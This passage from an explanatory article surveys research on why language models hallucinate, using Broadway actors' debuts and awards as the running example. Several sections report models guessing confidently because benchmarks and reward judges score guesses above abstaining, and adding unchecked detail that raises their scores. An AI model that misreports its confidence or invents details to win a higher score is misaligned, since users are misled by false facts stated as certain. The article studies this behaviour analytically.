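The sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, matters much more. For 1,000 mentions it is about 2.4, which is larger than any possible error rate. The formula therefore gives no guarantee at this size, and the 20% is only a rough estimate. If the singleton rate stays the same, the guarantee approaches 20% as the number of mentions grows.

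| Mentions of debut dates (N) | Sampling term | Guaranteed minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

A δ of 0.05 would lower each of these percentages by five points.

No one could prove a minimum error rate much above the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the text and guesses evenly among the possible answers when it answers any other question. Given enough mentions, its error rate in this example would be about 20%.

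### Do awards fit the argument?

Some arbitrary facts appear too often in training text for the bound to matter. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles, which authors, institutions and indexes list in many places. Few references should appear only once, so the bound does not explain why models have invented them. The researchers suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

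Winners of major prizes are probably similar. A Tony win appears in lists of winners, news reports and biographies, whereas a nomination for a regional theatre award may appear on only one page. The bound would then explain errors about minor prizes and nominations better than errors about Tony winners. This is an inference from how often such facts are likely to appear, not a tested result.

Many questions about awards also have too few wrong answers for the singleton bound. Whether an actress won or was only nominated has one wrong answer, so the term 2/m equals 2 and there is no guarantee at all. The Tonys' eight performing categories leave seven wrong answers, and 2/7 is about 29%, which is more than the whole singleton rate in the example. For multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound:

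err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

Here C is the number of choices, and opt is the lowest error rate any judge built from that type of model can achieve. With two choices, the model's error rate is at least opt.

Awards are not entirely arbitrary either, since a celebrated career makes a win more likely. The false claim that Meryl Streep won three Tonys is therefore a poor example of the singleton argument.

### A test with film credits

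Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with real film credits. They turned records from the film database IMDb into statements with six parts: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They then trained very simple models, which generate each part based only on the one before it, on sets of 10,000 statements. By changing how often statements repeated, they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose almost linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

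They also deliberately made models miscalibrated by giving some training statements extra weight, which left the singleton rate unchanged. Extra weight on about 6% of the statements halved hallucination in some cases. When they trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. With two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Miscalibration can therefore lower the error rate, but it doesn't always.

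These results support the direction of the relationship more than its exact size. The coefficients varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not try to verify it strictly. The language models date from around 2019 and are tiny by current standards. The published paper names two reviewers, Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

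Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Training after pretraining can reduce it, but makes the model less calibrated. They also accept that the minimum rate might be lower for real text, for example because most documents contain several facts, while their proof allows only one per document.

Other researchers have used the theory of computation to argue that hallucination is inevitable. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), two groups proved that no computable model can learn every true function or verify every truth. Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but their inequality implies that it cannot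 be calibrated. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The dispute continued in later papers such as *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025).

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a theorem from the theory of computation about systems that always answer and that, if they answer a question correctly, also answer every rewording of it correctly. Such a system must hallucinate infinitely often on some problems, even in basic arithmetic. Here too, a system can avoid this by saying "I don't know" at the right points. The theorem does not apply directly to current language models, which may not be that consistent across rewordings.

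Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replaced calibration with a weaker condition, that the model gives some probability to statements absent from its training text. If there are at most K true statements and |U| statements that the text does not contain, the chance that such a model gives some probability to a falsehood is at least 1 − K/|U|. This is close to 1 because plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. More training text does not help as long as the model keeps producing new statements. But the proof assumes that the model cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could help the model tell them apart, which would reduce hallucination while still letting it say new things.

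A system that abstains on every question never hallucinates but is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how many questions a system can answer correctly without ever hallucinating. Even a calibrated model can lose many valid answers when it abstains to avoid errors. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers.

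The bound does not carry over directly to chatbots, because instruction tuning changes calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, across six pairs of models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased a standard measure of calibration error by 13.1%. A larger δ weakens the guarantee of errors, but a chatbot does not necessarily make fewer of them, since an overconfident model is miscalibrated and often wrong. A chatbot could avoid many of these errors by abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers mostly use tests that reward guessing.

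## Why do instruction-tuned models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Developers could train a model to say when it has no usable record of an actor's Broadway debut, since they choose the example answers for instruction tuning and decide which responses to reward. But three parts of the process encourage guessing. The example answers can contain facts that the base model never learned, preference training can favour long and detailed responses, and most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining. Researchers have studied the first two effects in experiments, while the claim that the tests encourage guessing rests more on an argument about incentives.

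### Example answers with unfamiliar facts

Suppose a training example asks where an actor made her debut, and a person has looked up the answer. If the base model has stored that fact, the example trains it to state the fact. Otherwise, the example trains it to produce a title and a year that it has no stored information to support. Researchers had long suspected that examples of the second kind teach models to make things up, and two studies tested this idea in 2024.

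Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first measured what a base model knew. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, questions made from Wikidata facts and collected 170 answers to each, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, which was true of 36% of the facts, and sorted the rest into three grades of knowledge. When they asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, for example, the model's most probable answers included film director and actor. The right answer, journalist, appeared only among the randomly sampled answers, so they classed the fact as weakly known.

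They then trained the model on sets of examples that were equal in size but contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. With further training the model learned them too, and its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

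accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model had learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. In the most extreme case, where the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training set.

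After a model was trained on answers it did not already know about where places are located, it also made more errors on questions about who founded organisations. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without knowledge.

The answers in the training examples mattered more than the questions. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set with equal numbers of facts the model knew and facts it didn't, and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

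Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, examined how a model responds when it has no stored answer. During training, a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would then give that kind of answer whenever a question was unfamiliar.

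The experiments testing this used Llama-2 7B and multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the training set, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The trained model mostly chose correctly on familiar test questions, but the less familiar the question, the closer it came to splitting its choices evenly between B and C, whatever the right answer was. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread over all four letters, the model's guesses were too. On open-ended questions, a model trained on true answers to unfamiliar questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar, while a model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" abstained more often. By the same logic, examples that answer questions about obscure debuts with a title and a year would teach a model to answer all such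 questions that way.

More accurate examples can therefore produce a less accurate model. Lin and colleagues let Llama-2 7B consult retrieved documents while writing biographies, which raised its factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model on these biographies and tested it without the documents. Its precision was 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained on biographies that the base model had written from memory. The gap was much larger in preference training. When they used the document-based biographies as the preferred responses and those written from memory as the rejected ones, precision fell to 23.5%, compared with 41.6% when both were written from memory.

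### Does training create a habit or damage stored facts?

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how training on new facts leads models to hallucinate. They invented people, each with a year of birth, year of death, subject of study and university. They gave a model some of these facts in extra pretraining, so they knew exactly which ones it had seen. They then trained it to answer questions, replacing all the examples for one attribute with facts about people it had never seen. Accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. It also fell on the other attributes and on real questions drawn from Wikidata.

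Dang and colleagues found that a small number of unfamiliar examples did much more damage when the training set contained no familiar ones of the same kind. This suggests that, in a training set with many familiar examples about films and a few obscure ones about stage debuts, the debut examples would do more harm than their number implies unless the set also included some well-known debuts. After training on unfamiliar facts, the model also attended less to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. Most of their experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three passes through the data, which is close to ordinary practice. The damage can therefore occur without the very long training runs in which Gekhman and colleagues found it.

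In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with open models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93%, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown facts, but it did not drop when they trained only on known facts. Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of answering explains the drop. They taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. The model learned both sets completely. Training on a million invented facts reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, and by at most 4 when they had codes.

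If the harm came only from learning to answer without knowledge, the random codes should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. When the model's representations of two names overlap, changing the answer for one also shifts the answer for the other. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece. In a version of the experiment with 10,000 facts, they mixed pieces of code into the realistic names, and accuracy on real places fell less as the names became less realistic. Performers may be prone to this interference because they often share first names or surnames, but the experiment used only places. Another possible explanation for the codes' smaller effect is that the model could tell them from names and learned to answer without knowledge only about codes.

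The two explanations mostly concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before training, so their result explains how a model loses the ability to recall a debut. Kang and colleagues' result concerns debuts that the model could never recall. Interference also can't explain why changing the example answers turns guesses into abstentions. Little-known people are often missing from the model's memory, so for them the learned way of answering seems more important than interference.

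Ordinary instruction tuning may also cause only a small loss of stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 general instructions. Its final accuracy on known facts was only 2.6 points below the base model's, though it was 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs.

### Rewards for detail

In preference training, the second step of instruction tuning, developers reinforce the responses that a judge prefers. Suppose a model has reliably stored an actor's debut but assigns only a 30% probability to the actor having won a particular award. If the judge prefers detailed responses and doesn't check the award, mentioning it raises the response's score whether or not the actor won it.

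Lin and colleagues report, for example, that Llama-2 70B answered AlpacaEval's Broadway question with a list of names after training only on human-written answers. The versions with preference training added details about each actor. The false claim that Meryl Streep won three Tonys must therefore have come from one of these versions, since the first reply contained only names.

Measurements on biographies of 183 people show the same tendency. The instruction-tuned model scored its own responses on how well they followed the instruction, so the scores drew on no knowledge of these people beyond the model's own.

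| Version of Llama-2 70B | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After training on human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After preference training as well | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Meta's own chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

Preference training made the biographies 22% longer, adding a net average of 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones. On AlpacaEval's instructions, an automated judge preferred the resulting model to the earlier version 73% of the time. But the number of wrong claims had risen even more in the step before, when the model learned from human-written answers. Those answers taught it to write at greater length and may also have contained facts that it lacked. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

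Answers can become more detailed without becoming less precise. On the factual instructions in AlpacaEval, preference training raised the number of wrong claims per answer from 29.0 to 34.6, but precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6% because the number of correct claims grew faster.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, isolated the effect of length by asking one model, GPT-4o, for biographies of different lengths. They checked each claim against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, against Google results. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one.

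Zhao and colleagues concluded that, as a model writes, it mostly runs out of facts it has stored reliably and turns to less certain ones. Precision dropped more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. To test whether early mistakes lead to later ones, they put an error into the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. The precision of the second sentence fell by only half a point, and later sentences were no worse than usual. A model would run out of reliable facts sooner for a minor actor than for a star, so an answer about the minor actor should contain more errors than one of the same length about the star.

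*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones and sometimes ask for more detail, so part of the preference for length may be reasonable. Not all judges share that preference, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which developers train to act as judges, on school-level maths problems. One of them picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was wordy and 49.5% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. This suggests that a preference for length depends on the judge, although the test used maths solutions rather than biographies.

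Developers can also reward detail so heavily that a judge likes the answers less. In an experiment in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained with a reward for factual precision and a large bonus for detail made 88% more claims than the base model. Its precision was 22 points higher, but a judge preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time.

The problem therefore seems to be unchecked detail more than detail itself, and judges are least able to check claims about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model to score facts in biographies and plot summaries, using text written by GPT-3.5. The model overestimated scores more when the subject was less familiar, so it could give credit for an invented prize in a minor actor's biography.

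Even rewards designed for accuracy can favour longer answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines the reward S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. An answer with 16 out of 20 is equally precise but scores 16/21, or 0.76. This reward still discourages wild guesses, because adding an eleventh claim to the shorter answer raises the expected score only if that claim has more than a 73% chance of being supported.

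### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Suppose a model has probability p of correctly naming the year of a person's debut. Answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even picking at random from 50 possible years earns 0.02 points on average.

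A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Kalai and colleagues propose setting k to t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the examiner wants before a model answers. Answering then beats abstaining when

p > (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t.

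For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2, which does not match its formula and would set the threshold at two-thirds.) If a model is 60% confident that an actor made her debut in 1994, giving that year has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 points, so it should answer.

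| Chance of being right | Expected points, no penalty | Expected points, penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Expected points, penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Models respond to such incentives when the points are part of their training. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2 7B, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. In one version, abstaining also scored −3, and the model guessed more as the questions became less familiar. In another, abstaining scored 0, and the model abstained more as the questions became less familiar. In that version, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

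It is less certain how much public benchmarks influence the training of chatbots. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular ones and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance might score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. The review shows which behaviour scores well, but not how far developers train their models to get high scores. Most of the ten benchmarks test subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so any effect on questions about actors would come from a general habit of always answering. Kalai and colleagues also note that training after pretraining reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

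More accurate models would still need to abstain sometimes. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues point out that some real questions have no available answer, regardless of a model's size or search ability. A question about a debut that nobody recorded would be one example.

### Open rubrics

Some exams for people, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT, subtract points for wrong answers. The instructions state the penalty so that candidates can decide when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to do the same by stating the penalty in every question. In notes from Kalai's March 2026 lecture at MIT, they call this an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the model does not receive the scoring rules.

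They want the penalty stated because no single penalty suits every use and developers are unlikely to agree on a hidden one. With a hidden penalty, whether a model that often abstains outscores one that often guesses depends on the size of the penalty, whereas one model could do best at every stated penalty by adjusting when it abstains. They also want to change the established benchmarks rather than add more specialised tests of hallucination, because a model that does well on a specialised test can still rank below others on the benchmarks that get the most attention.

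The lecture notes describe a case study with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As a simple safeguard, the researchers had each model answer every question twice and reply "I don't know" if it judged that its answers disagreed. This reduced the number of both hallucinations and correct answers. The safeguard lowered the models' net scores under a closed rubric, so a developer aiming for a high score would have left it out, but it raised net scores under an open rubric that offered partial credit for abstaining. All four models also abstained more often when the question stated the rubric.

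The case study shows that these models can adjust to a stated rule, but one remaining difficulty is choosing the penalty. The lecture notes mention a scheme that Anthropic used in 2026, which gives one point for a correct answer, minus one for an error and zero for abstaining. A model that is right more than half the time still gains by guessing under this scheme. The harm from an error also depends on the situation. A wrong birthday usually does little harm, but it could be serious if a hospital uses the date to identify a patient.

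Another difficulty is that a model can apply a threshold only if it can estimate its own chance of being right fairly well. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Kalai show that an instruction alone is not always enough. People who ask a chatbot about Broadway actors also rarely state a penalty, so open rubrics would help them only if training with stated penalties also made the model more careful when none is stated. The threshold rule also applies to one answer at a time, but a biography contains dozens of claims, each with its own chance of being right, so the model would have to decide separately whether to include each credit and prize.

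### Why the wording stays confident

A model could also express uncertainty, for example by writing that an actor "probably" made her debut in 1994. Such wording would be informative if claims with "probably" were wrong more often than claims without it. But little in the training described above rewards a model for matching its wording to its chance of being right. People who write example answers can look up a fact and then state it plainly. On a test that checks only the date, "1994" and "probably 1994" earn the same point, and a vaguer answer may earn none. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering a question about a date with "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". The exact date might earn a point even when the model has good grounds only for the season.

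Instruction-tuned models may also guess because they become less calibrated after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. However, OpenAI measured the model's internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, and not how often a chatbot's wording is overconfident.

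In Kang and colleagues' experiments with plot summaries, a model trained on ordinary example answers gave about as much detail on unfamiliar works as on familiar ones, but more of the detail was false. It described *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet series, as the story of a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. Nothing in that description would suggest to a reader that the series was less familiar to the model than *The Hobbit*.

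Adding expressions of doubt to the training examples solves the problem only if they go with questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues used "I don't know" as the answer to randomly chosen training questions, in the same proportion as when they had used it only for unfamiliar ones. The resulting model abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Developers therefore have to find out which facts the base model lacks, and this can take a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort the facts in their dataset.

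## Why is it harder to list people than to describe one?

Training text prepares a model better for questions that name a person, such as "Where did Kelli O'Hara make her Broadway debut?", than for questions that need names as the answer, such as "Which actors began on Broadway?" Biographies, encyclopedia articles and programme notes usually open with the person's name, so they train a model to predict the details after seeing the name, but rarely the name after seeing the details. Cast lists put the show before the names, but they help more with a question about one show than with a question about every show.

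### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed how much the order of information in the training text can matter. The researchers invented celebrities with one-line descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and trained GPT-3 on sentences about them. The name always came before the description for 30 of the celebrities and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

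| Order in the training text | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers reversed the first order, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on facts about other celebrities in both orders. The models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the difficulty was in recalling facts from training, not in the logic.

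Berglund and colleagues also tested real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then asked it for the child of each of the 1,573 parents it had named. GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

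This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the researchers could not see how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained on invented biographies, which all opened with the person's name. The models almost never identified a person from a description, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Repeating the full name in every sentence did not help, perhaps because a model can copy a repeated name from earlier in the text without recalling it. Accuracy improved only when some attributes came before the name first appeared. An article that opens with an actor's name may therefore do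 little to help a model identify her from a description of her debut.

### Causes and current models

Much of the later research attributes the problem to the training objective. Llama learns to predict text from left to right, whereas GLM learns to fill in blanks. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM scored about 80% on a reversed task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. They argue that even training on the whole internet would not remove the problem, because most facts are rare. For example, a minor actor's debut may appear in the training text in only one order.

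Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods on four sets of reversal tests. A method worked only if it explicitly trained the model to predict the entity that normally comes first, such as the person's name. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact it could use either way. Left-to-right models may not need a new training objective, since *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a solution that changes only the training data.

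Current models still show a gap, though a much smaller one. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts in reverse, about nine percentage points less than in the original direction, and 12 of the 13 models Calderon and colleagues tested did worse in reverse. When the researchers offered multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce. Reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap to two points. These results cannot be compared directly with the near-zero scores from 2023, because real facts often appear in both orders in training text.

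The reversed questions used by Calderon and colleagues also had a single correct answer each. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid reversal. O'Hara made her Broadway debut in *Jekyll & Hyde*, but she may not be the only person who did. To list everyone who began on Broadway, a model has to recall many names and leave out those that do not fit.

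### Three readings of "began on Broadway"

The correct list also depends on what "began" means. It could refer to an actor's first professional job, first notable role or first Broadway credit. The table applies these readings to five imaginary careers.

| Actor | Career | First job on Broadway | First notable role on Broadway | Has a first Broadway credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Became known in her first job, a Broadway lead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
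| B | Started in a Broadway chorus, became known on television | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Worked in regional theatre, then became known on Broadway | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Became a film star, then first appeared on Broadway at 50 | No | No | Yes |
| E | Became known off-Broadway and never appeared on Broadway | No | No | No |

The first reading gives A and B, the second gives A and C, and the third gives everyone but E. The third includes every actor who has appeared on Broadway, but it is an easy mistake to make because biographies often mention a "Broadway debut" without saying what came before it. Elaine Stritch, who worked professionally before she reached Broadway, belongs on the third list but not the first.

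Researchers usually score a list by its precision and recall. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) defines them as

precision = |G ∩ T| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ T| / |T|

G is the set of answers the model gives, T is the set of correct answers, and G ∩ T contains the answers in both. Precision is |G ∩ T|/|G|, the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is |G ∩ T|/|T|, the share of the correct answers that the model gives. Many tests combine the two in an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

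Suppose a model lists A, B and D. If "began" means the first job, two of the three names are correct and none is missing, so precision is 67% and recall is 100%. If it means the first notable role, precision falls to 33% and recall to 50%. If it means the first Broadway credit, precision is 100% and recall is 75%. Someone who asks a chatbot this question probably wants a few good examples, in which case precision matters more than recall.

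Even people who try to write precise list questions often fail. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) had annotators write questions with objective answers, and reviewers marked 2,502 of about 10,000 drafts as vague. The researchers later checked 481 finished questions and found errors in eight, mostly because of ambiguous wording.

### Tests of questions with many answers

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested models on 56 questions of the form "Who are some [profession]s who were born in [city]?" Wikidata typically listed about 600 correct people for each question, so the researchers measured precision and did not expect a complete list. Llama 65B, a base model, gave an average of 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones per question, a precision of about 17%. But when the researchers asked about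 each listed person separately, for example where that person was born, about 70% of the answers were correct.

The two percentages measure different things, but together they show that a model can put someone on a list and then contradict itself when asked about that person. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, yet correctly answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues used such checks to correct the lists.

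Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) built *QAMPARI*, a benchmark whose 2,000 development and test questions have at least five answers each and 13 on average. They generated most of the questions from Wikidata relations, including questions about who received a given award. Without search, a version of GPT-3 had an F1 score of 13.8%, with 17.4% precision and 12.9% recall. The best system with search had an F1 score of 32.8%.

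Some of the answers that counted as wrong were probably correct. One researcher spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 questions looking for missing answers, and found about three per question on average. Adding them raised the models' precision somewhat but did not change their ranking. A list of Broadway actors would be at least as hard to score fairly, since no reference list is likely to contain every correct name.

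Questions that combine conditions are harder still. For *QUEST* (2023), Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues wrote 3,357 queries by combining Wikipedia categories, and found that search systems struggled most with "and" and "not". "Which actors began on Broadway and won an Oscar but never a Tony?" uses both. By 2026, an extended version of the test had 11,854 queries, according to *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026). Both versions test search, not memory. To test memory, Dhuliawala and colleagues turned 55 of the simplest categories into questions such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films". Llama 65B answered them with 12% precision.

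*ListQA* shows how much newer models have improved and how much they still miss. Its 9,045 questions, many of them about awards, each have three to ten answers. One asks which films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. A model named three of the four winners but also listed *Wonderlus*, which was only nominated, so its precision and recall were both 75%. On another question, a model named two of the four years in which Dua Lipa's work received a choreography nomination, so its precision was 100% and its recall 50%.

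Among 31 models answering from memory without reasoning, GPT-5.4 had the best F1 score, at 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested only with reasoning, scored 60.7%. Reasoning explains only part of that difference, since it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 34.6% to just 37.9%. Giving Opus 4.6 the relevant Wikipedia page raised its score to 84.7%, so most of its errors came from failing to recall the facts rather than failing to arrange them in a list. Formatting also affected the scores somewhat, because a correct fact outside the required list structure earned no credit.

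Every model scored lower on questions that asked for details about each item. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on plain lists and 24.9% on lists with details, such as the recipient and result for each award. The Broadway question is the harder kind because it asks for the actors and their awards.

### Fifteen claims in one answer

Suppose an answer names five actors and gives a debut production, a debut year and an award for each. That makes 15 claims. If each claim has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^15.

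| Accuracy per claim | All three claims about one actor right | All 15 claims right | Average number of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 86% | 46% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

For a 90% chance that the whole answer is right, each claim would need to be 99.3% accurate.

Treating errors as independent is only an approximation, because they tend to occur together. A model that names the wrong debut production will probably get the year wrong too. It may also make false claims to support its first mistake. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then supported with a false explanation. Yet the models could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for cases where a model commits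 to an early error and then makes others that it would otherwise have avoided. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations between pieces of text, through which a false statement early in an answer makes related false statements more likely.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the effect in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger models still made fewer errors. The chance that a claim following a supported one was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest.

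Errors could also cluster because some topics are harder. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. In another experiment, a stronger model adjusted the smaller model's word probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This suggests that early errors do cause later ones, although the stronger model may also have supplied some missing knowledge. But Zhao and colleagues saw almost no effect when they put an error into the first sentence of a GPT-4o biography. Snowballing may therefore depend on the model, or on whether the model made the error itself.

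Snowballing changes the 15-claim calculation only slightly, because errors after the first don't affect the chance of a perfect answer. Suppose average accuracy is 95%, but a claim is 1.71 times as likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. The chance that all 15 claims are right is then about 48%, compared with 46% without snowballing. At 90% accuracy, it is about 23% instead of 21%.

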